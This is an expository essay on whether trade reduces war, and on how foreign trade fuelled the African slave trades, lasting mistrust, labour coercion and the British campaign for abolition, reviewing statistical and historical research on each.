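The long-run evidence on violence looks more encouraging, but much of it concerns murder rather than war. The psychologist Steven Pinker told Reason that European homicide rates had fallen from between 30 and 100 per 100,000 people a year in the Middle Ages to one or two. In an essay for Edge, he cited the criminologist Manuel Eisner, who collected hundreds of local estimates and found a steep decline in every country he analysed. England's rate fell from 24 in the fourteenth century to 0.6 in the twentieth. The science writer Michael Shermer cites a rate of 110 for fourteenth-century Oxford, which suggests that a single town could be much more violent than the country around it.

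Historians have to guess at medieval populations, so these murder rates are rough. But the estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of 40 to erase the decline in England. A single murder also can't change a country's rate much, and the same trend appears in many places.

The decline is more certain than its cause. Pinker puts the state first, because a government that punishes violence removes much of the reason for feuds and pre-emptive attacks. He puts commerce second, because killing a trading partner means losing the benefits of trade. He also credits the growing influence of women, wider reading and travel, and the use of reason. In much of Europe, courts, towns, schools and markets grew over the same centuries, so the homicide figures cannot show how much commerce contributed.

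In *The Decline of Violence*, a 2012 public talk, Pinker put war deaths in non-state societies at an average of 524 per 100,000 people a year, compared with 144 for Germany in the twentieth century, including both world wars, and 135 for Russia. The anthropologist Dean Falk and her co-author Charles Hildebolt argued in 2017 that such differences reflect population size, not how violent the societies are. One death in a band of 200 people is equivalent to 500 per 100,000, and a large country cannot send nearly as large a share of its people into battle as a small band can. Even if Pinker is right, his comparison provides evidence about the effects of living under a state but little about the effects of trade.

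### Whether the peace since 1945 is a trend

The most important claim for the theory that trade reduces war is that large wars between states became rarer after 1945, during what is often called the long peace. Trade grew enormously in the same decades. But the largest wars are so rare and so deadly that a long quiet period may be luck.

The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in the 1940s that new wars begin at random at a constant average rate, and that their sizes follow a power law, in which the probability that a war kills x people is proportional to x raised to the power −α. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, estimated α at 1.53 for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. At that value, wars that exceed a given size are only about 3.4 times as common as wars that exceed ten times that size. If the heights of Americans followed a power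 law with their present average, Clauset writes, one person would be as tall as the Empire State Building and 180 million would stand 17 centimetres tall. Someone who walked past them in random order would see long runs of tiny people and might wrongly conclude that giants had died out. Similarly, a long period without a large war could occur by chance even if such wars had not become less likely.

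Clauset studied the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 and called the deadliest quarter "large", which meant at least 26,625 battle deaths. A large war began every 6.2 years on average before 1940, and every 12.8 years afterwards. To test whether luck could explain the change, he simulated many histories, keeping the date of each war but drawing its size at random from the full list. In 62 per cent of them, a stretch occurred that was at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940.

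This test checks for a quiet stretch anywhere in the record, because people noticed the long peace only after it had begun. The result is less extreme if the dates are chosen in advance. With 24 large wars in 181 years, a constant rate would give eight or nine in the 64 years from 1940 to 2003. There were five, and chance would produce five or fewer about 15 per cent of the time, which would still be weak evidence of a trend.

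Clauset estimates that the postwar pattern would have to last about another hundred years to be statistically significant. Large wars are so rare that his test could easily miss a real improvement, and he says it rules out only a dramatic one. He also suggests that Europe may have become more peaceful while other regions became less so. If nothing has changed, the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War is about 43 per cent per century.

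Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, reached a similar conclusion from 565 conflicts over two thousand years, including civil wars and some mass killings by dictators. Conflicts that killed at least five million people came 93 years apart on average. If such conflicts occur at random, nearly half of the gaps between them should last 70 years or more. Cirillo and Taleb also estimate that the average death toll in past conflicts understates the true average by about half, because the worst possible wars have not happened yet.

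In 2015 Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb wrote that the data neither supported nor contradicted a structural change in violence. Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) concludes that the risk of violent conflict "has not been decreasing". Their evidence supports the earlier, more modest claim.

The dispute is partly about whether to count war deaths in absolute numbers or per head. Pinker divides deaths by world population, which makes old wars look worse. When Cirillo and Taleb did the same, the average gap between the deadliest conflicts fell from 93 years to 35. Clauset objects that this assumes that wars grow in proportion to population, for which there is little evidence. But estimating a person's chance of dying in a war requires a rate per head, while absolute numbers are better for finding out whether states have become less likely to start large wars.

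In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller found no general decline in how often states used force against one another over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, although the rate fell after the Cold War. He also found no sign that wars had become less likely to escalate to high death tolls once they began. Pinker said in *A History of Violence* (2011) that the decline of violence had not been steady and might not continue. His evidence that homicide has fallen is strong, but nobody can yet tell whether large wars have become less likely, let alone whether trade was the reason.

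### Partners, rivals and other suppliers

Researchers can learn more about trade by comparing pairs of countries, because small clashes are much more common than large wars. Erik Gartzke did this with post-1950 data in *The Capitalist Peace* (2007). He found that economic development, open capital markets and similar foreign-policy interests predicted peace, and that democracy no longer did once he accounted for them.

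Gartzke's explanation of how development reduces war resembles Angell's second argument. Rich countries gain less from conquest because their wealth depends on skills and capital, which are harder to seize than farmland or mines. Open capital markets could also help, because a leader who threatens war frightens investors and so loses investment. A rival who sees the leader accept that loss can tell that the threat is serious, and may offer a compromise before anyone fights. However, many of the rich market economies in those decades were allies of the United States against the Soviet Union, which may explain part of the peace between them.

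In *Economic Interdependence: A Path to Peace or a Source of Interstate Conflict?* (1996), Katherine Barbieri had found almost the opposite for pairs of countries in an earlier period, 1870 to 1938. Pairs with low to moderate interdependence had fewer military disputes, but those with very extensive ties had more. Close partners have more to quarrel about, and one may fear that the other will exploit its dependence.

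The results also depend on how researchers measure dependence. Barbieri divided a country's trade with one partner by its total trade, while some of her critics divided it by national income. A country that trades little, and only with one neighbour, is highly dependent by the first measure and hardly dependent by the second. The second measure is closer to what the country would lose in a war.

Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, offer a reason why trade could have both effects. Suppose the country in the opening example could buy the same goods elsewhere for slightly more, so that it would lose only 1 a year without its neighbour's trade. The loss is then worth 9, less than the 20 it could gain from the territory. Trade with the rest of the world therefore reduces a country's loss from a war with any one neighbour.

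In a model by Martin and colleagues, governments bargain without knowing how much the other side would concede, and a dispute can escalate when talks fail. Countries that trade more with each other have more to lose from escalation, so they are less likely to let it happen. In *Make Trade not War?*, they tested the model on military conflicts between 1950 and 2000, using instrumental variables, among other methods, to separate trade's effect on peace from peace's effect on trade. They found that trade between two countries lowered their risk of conflict, while openness to trade with everyone else raised it. Both effects were strongest for countries close to each other. An earlier version of the paper suggested that this could explain why wars had become more local and less global.

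The finding is consistent with Jha's evidence that a minority was safer when nobody else could supply what it sold. It also means growing world trade need not make war rarer overall, since it can strengthen some ties while making others easier to replace. But the military disputes in such data range from displays of force to full wars, and small clashes greatly outnumber wars. The results may therefore be weak evidence about a war like the First World War.

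### When leaders expect to lose trade

Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that leaders care less about present trade than about the trade they expect. In the opening example, peace was worth 27 because trade would continue. If the leaders are convinced that their neighbour is about to cut them off, they expect to lose that trade even at peace, so they may as well take the territory worth 20. They may also hope to seize the goods they can no longer buy. Heavy dependence on trade therefore gives a country a strong reason for either peace or war, depending on whether it expects to keep its access.

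Japan in 1941 is the clearest example of dependence on trade contributing to war. It imported most of its oil from the United States, which cut off supplies that summer, and in December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and moved to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. Fears of losing imports also existed before the First World War. Angell quotes the American naval strategist Alfred Mahan, who thought that Germany needed secure imports of food and raw materials, but that Britain's navy gave Britain potential control of German commerce.

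The Japanese case also raises a problem for Copeland's theory. The United States imposed the embargo because Japan was already at war in China and had moved troops into southern Indochina. Japan's leaders expected to lose trade partly because of their own aggression, so the embargo explains the timing of the attack on the United States better than it explains Japan's expansion. Historians must rely on documents to infer what leaders expected, and leaders who want a war have a reason to exaggerate threats to supplies.

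Recent conflict data give little support to the expectation that trade would end war. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), a database of armed conflict, recorded eight conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most since its records began in 1946. About 244,600 people died in organised violence of all kinds in 2025. The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 of them and accounted for about 62 per cent of all battle deaths, so one war can determine whether a year looks peaceful.

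The record number of conflicts is less dramatic than it sounds, because a clash with 25 battle deaths can count as a conflict and there are several times as many pairs of states as in 1946. The war in Ukraine is far above Clauset's threshold for a large war, but it doesn't settle the argument about the long peace, because at the postwar rate we would expect one or two large wars between 2004 and 2025.

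The countries that fought each other in 2025 varied in how much they had traded. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) lists India and Pakistan, which had cut off most of their trade in 2019, and Israel and Iran, which had almost none. These two conflicts are what we would expect if trade deters war, although hostility had also destroyed the trade. But the list also includes Thailand and Cambodia, and Afghanistan and Pakistan, which traded heavily across their borders.

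Governments have also used trade to put pressure on other countries. In April 2025, days after the United States announced new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for several rare-earth metals that foreign carmakers and arms manufacturers needed. A country that responds by finding other suppliers becomes harder to coerce. By Martin and colleagues' reasoning, it also has less to lose from a war with its old supplier.

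## The African slave trades and distrust

A country that attacks a trading partner risks losing the trade, but a ruler on the coasts of Africa could gain trade by attacking his neighbours, because foreign merchants bought his prisoners. The ruler and the merchant each supplied what the other lacked and both profited, while the people they bought and sold gained nothing and could not refuse.

Merchants took enslaved people out of Africa across the Atlantic, the Sahara, the Red Sea and the Indian Ocean. The Atlantic trade was the largest. Whatley (2017), in *The gun-slave hypothesis and the 18th century British slave trade*, cites a figure of more than 13 million people from a database of voyages. The Saharan trade began around the second century AD, and Berggreen and Gokmen (2024), in *Heterogeneous Effects of the Slave Trade on Mistrust in Africa*, give estimates of five to nine million people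 over a millennium. Historians know less about the Red Sea and Indian Ocean trades. In 2008 the economist Nathan Nunn estimated that these two and the Saharan trade together took about 6 million people between 1400 and 1900, half his figure for the Atlantic trade.

The Atlantic total comes largely from shipping records, but nobody kept comparable records of Saharan caravans. Five to nine million people over a thousand years averages 5,000 to 9,000 a year, yet one historian whom Berggreen and Gokmen cite thought the Saharan trade never exceeded 5,000 a year. The Atlantic trade overtook it only in the seventeenth century, and at its peak carried more than 100,000 people a year. These totals leave out those who died in raids or on the march to the coast.

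### Guns for captives

Many historians believe that the Atlantic trade reinforced itself through a gun-slave cycle. A group sold captives to buy guns, which protected it and helped it take more captives. A neighbour that refused to take part had fewer guns and became an easier target.

Suppose that two neighbouring villages at peace have 10 units of wealth each. Without a foreign buyer, a village that raids the other ends up with 8, because it loses more in the fighting than it gains from the captives. Then a merchant offers guns for captives. A village that raids a peaceful neighbour then ends up with 12 and leaves the neighbour with 2, and if both raid, each has 5. Each village is better off raiding whatever the other does, since 12 is more than 10 and 5 is more than 2. Both therefore raid, and each ends up with half of what it had.

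These figures are invented. Villages that expect to remain neighbours for generations might still keep the peace for fear of retaliation, much as medieval merchants kept their word for fear of losing business. But guns weaken this restraint, because a village that strikes first may leave its neighbour unable to strike back.

People have argued since the eighteenth century about whether the slave trade caused the wars in which African rulers took captives. If the rulers would have fought those wars anyway, defenders of the trade could say that selling prisoners spared their lives. The abolitionist Thomas Clarkson replied that the trade caused the wars.

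The timing supports Clarkson. Until the late seventeenth century, Africans bought few European guns, because the Catholic Church forbade their sale to non-Christians and the older matchlock muskets worked badly in the tropics. Dutch and English Protestants ignored the ban. By the 1690s the more reliable flintlock was changing how armies fought along the Guinea coast, and slave exports from there were beginning to rise. According to one estimate that Whatley cites, firearm shipments to Africa grew from 20,000 a year in the 1680s to 200,000 a century later. Another puts them at 300,000 to 400,000 by the end of the eighteenth century. In 1730 the head of the Dutch trading post at Elmina, in present-day Ghana, wrote that European guns had "caused terrible wars" among rulers who then sold their prisoners.

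But people also used guns to hunt elephants and defend walled towns. In the Congo estuary, people fired muskets at funerals, kept them as signs of rank, and went on buying them after palm oil had replaced slaves as the main export. Historians such as John Thornton stress that Africans had owned and traded slaves long before Europeans arrived with new demand. King Osei Bonsu of Asante, also in present-day Ghana, told a British envoy around 1820, "I cannot make war to catch slaves in the Bush, like a thief." He added that when he killed an insolent king, the dead king's gold, slaves and people became his own. Osei Bonsu had reason to make his wars sound honourable, but even wars fought for political ends supplied captives, and guns may have made those wars easier to win.

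Whatley tested the cycle with annual British records from 1699 to 1807. Gunpowder exports to Africa and purchases of slaves rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.80, but this is weak evidence because both grew over the century. Stronger evidence is that when gunpowder shipments were unusually large for the state of the trade, slave exports rose the following year. Whatley repeated the test with 17 harmless goods in place of gunpowder and did not find the same effect. Higher slave exports in turn attracted more gunpowder for another two or three years.

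Whatley also used spare capacity in the British gunpowder industry as an instrument, since it affected merchants' shipments of powder to Africa, and reached similar results. The instrument is imperfect, because Britain's wars probably affected both spare capacity and the safety of slave ships. Whatley's estimate of the effect is also hard to believe, because it implies that 1 per cent more gunpowder raised slave exports by an average of 50 per cent over five years. Shipments of firearms rose at least tenfold in a century, so an effect that large would have produced far more slave exports than there were. There is therefore better evidence that guns and slaving encouraged each other than there is for the size of the effect.

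Groups that refused to sell captives were in danger, but some defended themselves without becoming raiders. Berggreen and Gokmen cite the historian Martin Klein, who found that peoples without a central state built walls, tunnels and hilltop villages, and that neighbouring villages formed alliances against raiders.

### War, courts and false friends

In the 1840s the German missionary and linguist Sigismund Koelle asked former slaves in Freetown, Sierra Leone, how they had lost their freedom. *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (Nunn and Wantchekon 2011) uses his record of 144 people. Kidnappers had seized about 40 per cent of them, and armies had captured 24 per cent. Relatives, friends or acquaintances had sold or tricked 19 per cent. The remaining 16 per cent had been enslaved through the courts, where people were accused of theft, adultery or witchcraft. A guilty verdict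 could enslave the whole family, and local leaders often used the courts to obtain slaves.

Koelle was collecting samples of more than a hundred languages, so his informants are not representative, and they describe only the last decades of the trade. His categories also leave out debt. On parts of the coast, borrowers pledged relatives as security for goods on credit, and a creditor could sell those relatives if the debt went unpaid.

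Betrayal was profitable partly because the buyer took the victim away. Someone cheated by a merchant in Cairo could complain to others, but a person on a ship to Brazil could neither retaliate nor warn anyone. A Portuguese writer described how the Beafares, in what is now Guinea-Bissau, took in visitors from the interior, offered to bring them to a party on a ship, and sold them there. In an earlier version of their paper, Nunn and Wantchekon (2009) retell a case from the 1850s in which a chief on the coast of present-day Ghana, jealous of the leader of a drumming group, arranged for a slave merchant to sell all 40 drummers. Europeans invited the group aboard a ship to perform, gave them rum, and sailed before the drummers understood what was happening.

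Earlier sources also describe such treachery. A tenth-century Persian geography mentions people who stole one another's children to sell to foreign merchants. In the 1450s the explorer Alvise Cadamosto reported that the king of Senegal had his own subjects kidnapped and sold many of them to Berber and Arab traders, and had recently begun to sell to Christians. These cases weaken the claim that Europeans introduced betrayal, but they support the broader claim that foreign buyers reward it.

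### Distrust a century later

Merchants took millions of people from their homes and sold them, and many more died or lost their families. That harm does not depend on whether the slave trades still affect people's attitudes today. Nunn and Wantchekon asked whether people became distrustful because of the danger and stayed that way after it ended. They reasoned that people cannot investigate everyone they meet, so they rely on rules of thumb. Where a friend might be a kidnapper, wary people would have fared better than trusting ones, and wariness would have spread.

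Nunn and Wantchekon took their evidence on attitudes from the 2005 round of the Afrobarometer, a survey of 17 sub-Saharan countries that asked people how much they trusted their relatives, neighbours, elected local council, own ethnic group and other ethnic groups. They scored the answers from 0, for "not at all", to 3, for "a lot". To estimate how many slaves came from each ethnic group, they combined shipping totals with records that named the origins of about 80,000 people in the Atlantic trade and 21,000 in the Indian Ocean trade. They left out the Saharan and Red Sea trades because the records of people's origins were too poor.

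They then compared about 20,000 people from 185 ethnic groups. They measured each group's exposure as the natural logarithm of one plus the number of people taken per unit of the group's land. The table shows how much lower trust was for each extra unit of exposure. One unit is close to one standard deviation of exposure, and each trust score also has a standard deviation of about 1.

| Trust in | Basic estimate | With controls for colonial rule and earlier prosperity | Using distance from the coast as an instrument |
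|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives | −0.13 | −0.18 | −0.19 |
| Neighbours | −0.16 | −0.20 | −0.25 |
| Local council | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.22 |
| Own ethnic group | −0.14 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| Other ethnic groups | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |

The basic estimates compare people in the same country and allow for age, sex, schooling, occupation, religion, living conditions and the ethnic mix of the district. The estimated effects are modest, and by Nunn and Wantchekon's figures, exposure to the slave trades accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in trust in neighbours. Trust in relatives and neighbours fell at least as much as trust in other ethnic groups, which fits the stories of victims being betrayed by people close to them.

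Groups that were already distrustful might have sold more of their own members, which would produce the same pattern. Nunn and Wantchekon therefore used the distance between each group's historical homeland and the coast as an instrument. Slavers took more people from groups near the ports, and most of the region had no overseas trade before the slave trade, so distance from the coast should not have affected trust before then. But Europeans also brought missions, railways and colonial rule to the coast. Nunn and Wantchekon controlled for these, as well as for fishing and distance from Saharan trade routes, and the estimates hardly changed.

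They also checked whether people near a coast are less trusting in places that had no such slave trade. In ten Asian countries, distance from the sea made no difference to trust in local government. In a sample from Britain, Norway, Sweden and Chile, it made no clear difference to trust in fellow citizens. A general effect of living near the sea is therefore unlikely, but Europeans may still have affected trust on the African coast in ways other than the slave trade.

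### Inherited norms or bad institutions

People might distrust others today because their parents taught them to, or because the slave trades left behind weak courts and corrupt officials who let people cheat. To separate these explanations, Nunn and Wantchekon used the fact that people who move keep the beliefs they learned at home but leave the old courts and councils behind. For 45 per cent of respondents, the number of slaves taken from their ethnic group differed from the number taken from the place where they now lived.

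When Nunn and Wantchekon included both measures in one regression, ancestry mattered more than place for trust in neighbours (estimates of −0.18 and −0.05) and in the local council (−0.10 and −0.05). They concluded that inherited norms were at least twice as important as local conditions. The comparison is least convincing for trust in relatives, because a person's relatives may still live in the old homeland under its institutions. People who move also tend to live in larger and more mixed towns, so they may not represent those who stay.

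Another test compared people who gave similar ratings to their councillors' honesty and work. In this comparison, the estimated effect of the slave trades on trust in the council was about half as large, −0.07 instead of −0.14. Bad councils may explain the other half. But distrustful people may also rate a decent council harshly, in which case inherited distrust explains more than this test suggests.

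Neither test can show how distrust passed from parents to children. Nunn and Wantchekon admit that slavers may have taken trusting people more often, leaving warier people behind. If trust is partly genetic, distrust could have persisted without anyone learning it.

### Checking the result

Several researchers have reproduced the 2005 results exactly, so a calculation error is unlikely. Deconinck and Verpoorten (2013) did so in *Narrow and scientific replication*, then repeated the analysis with the 2008 survey, which included two more countries and more ethnic groups. They confirmed the original finding. However, the link was weaker in 2008 in Berggreen and Gokmen's reanalysis. The estimate went from −0.13 in 2005 to −0.08 in 2008 for trust in relatives, and from −0.11 to −0.06 for trust in the local council. Differences of this size could be due to chance.

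The results from later surveys are more worrying. Zanella (2025), in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, reproduced the original findings from the 2005 data, but some of the central ones did not hold in survey rounds conducted after the 2011 paper. Berggreen and Gokmen suggest this may be because rounds after 2008 included far fewer ethnic groups and are therefore less comparable. But a norm that had lasted a century should not disappear in a decade or so. Either the later surveys measure it badly, or the 2005 survey made it look stronger and more general than it was.

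Berggreen and Gokmen's own findings suggest that it was less general. They used an ethnographic atlas to identify groups that had practised slavery before colonial rule. Among these groups, greater exposure to the slave trades was associated with less trust of every kind, by about 0.09 to 0.16 standard deviations. Among groups without slavery, exposure made no difference to trust in relatives or neighbours, and was associated with more trust in local councils and other ethnic groups. Berggreen and Gokmen suggest that these groups may have learned to cooperate against raiders, as the people in Klein's walled villages did.

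People may have found it easier to sell a neighbour where slavery was already accepted. But most of the atlas's descriptions date from after the foreign trade began, so that trade may have spread slavery within Africa. Berggreen and Gokmen found no sign that it did, though their estimate is too imprecise to rule this out.

The estimate for trust in neighbours also varied by region. It was −0.21 north of the eighth parallel, which runs through Benin and Nigeria, and −0.02 south of it, where more than three-quarters of the respondents lived. The southern estimate could easily be due to chance. Moving the line to the fourth parallel, so that all the West African countries in the survey were north of it, changed the results little. Distance from the coast, the instrument for slave exports, strongly predicts them among groups within 2,100 kilometres of the old Saharan trading centres, but hardly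 at all among those farther away. Berggreen and Gokmen attribute the regional difference to the older Saharan slave trade, but West Africa also differs from the rest of the continent in religion, climate and colonial history.

The original claim covered Africa, but the evidence that has held up is mostly from West Africa. In the surveys of 2005 and 2008, people there from ethnic groups that had lost many members to slavers were somewhat less trusting than others. The slave trades may well be the reason, since the pattern fits what former slaves and travellers described. But the result comes from a single map of ethnic groups, and Kelly's random maps showed that neighbouring places can produce strong correlations by chance. The failures in later surveys are a further reason not to rely on the exact estimates, or on the conclusion that inherited norms matter more than institutions.

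Cao and Rusch (2025), in *Modern Slavery and Mistrust*, looked for a similar link in present-day trafficking and found that people in Romania and India trusted each other less in areas where traffickers had more victims. But traffickers may choose places where people already distrust one another and seldom cooperate with the police. Because the trafficking continues, the finding cannot show whether distrust would outlast it. It does support the simpler idea that people trust others less when someone nearby might sell them.

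## Whether markets spread forced labour or ended it

Most of the captives whom merchants carried across the Atlantic grew crops such as sugar, coffee and cotton for export. Foreign demand therefore spread forced labour in the Americas and encouraged slave raids within Africa. Yet Britain, then the leading commercial nation, abolished its slave trade in 1807 and spent the next sixty years trying to stop other countries' slave trades. A model of forced labour helps explain how markets could spread it in some places and weaken it in others.

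### When force pays

In *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011), Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe an employer who can use force as well as wages. When he offers a worker terms, he also pays for what they call "guns", which can be guards, friendly courts, confiscated identity papers or anything else that makes refusing worse for her. If she refuses, she suffers the force and then gets her outside option, whatever she could earn elsewhere. The more force he has, the less he needs to offer her. He cannot dictate how hard she works, so he pays her after a good result and may punish her after a bad one.

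The employer pays the worker only when the result is good, and harder work makes a good result more likely. Force reduces that payment, so it saves the employer more on average when the worker works harder. He therefore uses more force when he wants more effort. If a is the probability of a good result, one more unit of force reduces the payment by 1 and saves him a on average. He adds force until the cost of another unit equals a.

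In this invented example, a planter's worker produces a good harvest four years in ten if she works lightly and eight if she works hard. Without force, the planter must pay her 10 after each good harvest for light work, or 20 for hard work. Guards cost him 6 a year and let him pay her 10 less each time. The table shows his average yearly profit.

| | Harvest sells for 20 | Harvest sells for 30 | Harvest sells for 30, with a town nearby |
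|---|---|---|---|
| Light work, no guards | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Light work, guards | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Hard work, no guards | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Hard work, guards | 2 | 10 | 2 |

At the lower price he does best without guards, but at the higher price he does best by hiring guards and driving her hard. In the last column a town offers her better work, so he must pay her 10 more after each good harvest, and the guards are no longer worth their cost. Whether guards are worth hiring depends on the gap between the value of the crop and the worker's outside option. Trade can widen this gap by raising the price of the crop, or narrow it by creating towns and jobs.

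In the model, force raises output but always lowers the total welfare of employer and worker, because it is a wasteful way of taking from the worker to give to the employer. Evidence that slaves were productive is therefore not evidence that slavery raised total welfare. A forced worker is also worse off with a more productive employer, who has more to gain from using force. Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that a market in slaves harms people who are already enslaved, because it tends to move them to more productive owners.

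When one employer uses force, escape also becomes less attractive for other employers' workers. Suppose a free job is worth 10, but half of all runaways end up with another master who uses 4 units of force. Running away is then worth only 6.

These employers sell in the same market but do not bid against one another for workers. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think this is realistic, since lords tied serfs to the land and slavers captured their victims. If workers could leave for whoever paid best, coercion would be pointless.

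### Grain for the west, cotton for the mills

Historians long disagreed about how a shortage of workers affects forced labour. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that scarcity encourages slavery and serfdom, because free workers would be expensive. Others pointed out that serfdom in western Europe declined after the Black Death made workers scarce. In the model, scarcity has both effects, because it raises the price of crops, which encourages forced labour, and also raises wages in the towns, which discourages it.

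In eastern Europe, landlords tightened serfdom as the population fell. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that this happened because western Europeans were buying large amounts of eastern grain, while eastern towns were too few and weak to offer serfs much refuge. They do not test this explanation. Powerful landlords may also have kept the towns weak, in which case the landlords' power, more than the grain trade, was the underlying cause.

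Egypt provides better evidence, because the rise in the price of its cotton had an outside cause, the American Civil War. Egypt's cotton exports quadrupled during the war. Egyptians had seldom used slaves in farming, but between the censuses of 1848 and 1868 the number of slaves in the countryside rose from about 40,000 to 145,000, or from 1 to 3 per cent of the rural population. The increase was larger in districts suited to cotton. In Egyptian cities, three-quarters of the slaves had been female, mostly domestic servants, but most of the additional slaves in the cotton districts were males of working age, so buyers probably wanted them for field work.

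Village headmen bought most of these slaves. The great landowners, who had soldiers at their disposal, forced local people to work for them instead. On average, their estates in the best cotton districts gained about 61 people compared with estates in the least suitable ones. This left fewer labourers for hire, and headmen bought more slaves in cotton districts where such estates had been strong before the boom. But the share of rural Egyptians living on large estates fell from 7 to 3 per cent over the same twenty years, so the boom may have concentrated this kind of forced labour in cotton districts without increasing the total. Only one census was taken before the boom, so researchers also cannot check whether the cotton districts were already changing.

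In 1877, under pressure from Britain, Egypt agreed to abolish slavery. Headmen then had to compete with the great estates for local workers. In parliament, headmen from cotton districts spoke at greater length against forced labour, though the evidence for this shift is weak. If the shift was real, competition for workers turned some former slave owners against another kind of coercion.

In the American South, slavery expanded along with the textile industry. The historian David Brion Davis wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1988 that British cotton imports quadrupled between 1785 and 1805, and that slaves grew almost all the cotton for British mills until the Civil War. Over fifty years, owners and traders moved some 900,000 enslaved people from the eastern seaboard to newer land in the south-west. Some escaped to the free states, but the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 made it easier for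 owners to recover them there, which in the model's terms worsened enslaved people's outside option.

Industry did not quickly end coercion in Britain either. Nineteenth-century employers could have workers prosecuted for leaving before their contracts ended. Research on these laws by Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman, cited by Acemoglu and Wolitzky, fits the prediction that employers use more coercion when demand for labour rises. Later in the century, rising demand for rubber had a similar effect in the Congo.

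### Whether British slavery had stopped paying

Markets may have spread slavery while it was profitable and then ended it once it no longer was. Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued this in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He held that slavery had helped to pay for the Industrial Revolution, but that exhausted soil, debt and inefficient labour then made the sugar colonies a burden on Britain. He admired the abolitionists as propagandists, but believed that "overproduction in 1833 demanded emancipation", and that overproduction had also brought about the end of the slave trade in 1807.

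In the most influential reply, *Econocide*, Drescher (1977) argued that Britain gave up the slave trade when British slavery was at the height of its potential. By his figures, trade with the West Indies grew sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century, and its share of British overseas trade did not begin a long decline until well after 1807. British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805–6.

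*Does Decline Make Sense?* (2003) revived part of Williams's case. Prices from the Jamaica Archives suggest that planters had produced too much sugar and faced a financial crisis just before 1807. Davis also thinks Drescher failed to explain why so many people at the time believed the islands were in decline. They may have been thinking of Barbados and other old colonies and overlooking newer ones such as Trinidad.

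Planters may well have been short of money in 1807, but the later success of rival slave economies is strong evidence against Williams's claim that overproduction had made slavery obsolete. Over the next 35 years, British West Indian sugar production fell by nearly a quarter, while production in those economies more than tripled. British planters could no longer buy captives from Africa, as planters in Cuba and Brazil still could, and the slave population of Britain's new sugar colonies shrank by 25 per cent between 1807 and 1834.

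### What abolition cost Britain

Britain lost money by abolishing slavery and the slave trade, although the size of the loss is uncertain. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) puts it at 1.78 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. By comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23 per cent in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996. About 5,000 British sailors, soldiers and officials also died, mainly from disease.

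Very little of this 1.78 per cent was government spending. The naval, legal and diplomatic effort cost 0.05 per cent, and the £20 million that Parliament paid to slave owners came to 0.09 per cent. Most of the rest was business that Britain would have done if it had kept its slave trade and slave colonies. Kaufmann and Pape count 0.55 per cent for the slave trade and its supplies, 0.54 per cent for lost exports to the West Indies and 0.23 per cent for shipping sugar. These estimates depend on guesses about what would have happened without abolition. They are too high if they count lost sales in full, because merchants and workers who lost this business could have turned to other trades. The items in the full list add up to 1.95 per cent. The excess over the stated total equals the entry for lost exports to West Africa, which may overlap with the slave-trade figure.

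Even a much smaller loss would be a problem for the view that Britain acted out of self-interest. Protecting sugar grown by free workers also had a visible cost to consumers of at least £5 million a year between 1835 and 1846. Some supporters of abolition accepted such losses from the beginning. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers petitioned against the slave trade in 1789, although they expected to sell less in Africa without it.

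The naval campaign had limited success for decades. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that the campaign occupied over 14 per cent of the Royal Navy's fleet at its peak, around 1850, and that patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. Traders still landed about 2.25 million Africans in the Americas between 1811 and 1860. The historian David Eltis, whose work Davis reviews, estimates that without British pressure they would have shipped about 290,000 more. The largest fall in the trade came when Brazil began to enforce its own ban in 1850, after British warships had entered its harbours and burned slave ships.

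Free trade made this campaign harder. In 1846 Parliament ended the higher duties on foreign sugar, so slave-grown sugar from Cuba and Brazil could compete on equal terms in Britain. Cuban and Brazilian planters expanded production and bought more slaves. By the late 1840s, slave exports from West Africa exceeded 78,000 a year, close to their all-time peak.

### Preachers, voters and parties

If abolition did not pay, why did Parliament vote for it? Kaufmann and Pape credit Protestant Dissenters, such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers, who worshipped outside the Church of England. Many believed that God would punish the whole nation for the sin of slavery. They also saw the planters as allies of the aristocrats and bishops who restricted Dissenters' rights at home. Their concern for Africans was real but condescending, since they knew little about African cultures and wanted to turn freed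 slaves into pious, obedient workers.

Rivalry between politicians gave this minority its influence. Before 1832 few Dissenters could vote, but campaigners collected about 390,000 signatures against the slave trade in 1791–2. Conservatives who wanted to appear responsive to the public found it safer to give up the slave trade than to reform Parliament. After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of voters. Between 1835 and 1857 the two main parties were never more than 16 percentage points apart in national elections, so either risked losing an election if it offended Dissenters.

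### Haskell and the distant sufferer

Markets might also have helped end forced labour less directly, by changing what people felt responsible for. The historian Thomas Haskell argued this in two essays in 1985. He observed that most of us know strangers are starving somewhere, and that we could sell our belongings and travel to feed one of them, but we do not feel like killers for staying at home. Haskell thought people blame themselves only for harm they can prevent by ordinary, familiar means. If a new invention made it easy to feed the stranger, doing nothing would begin to seem cruel.

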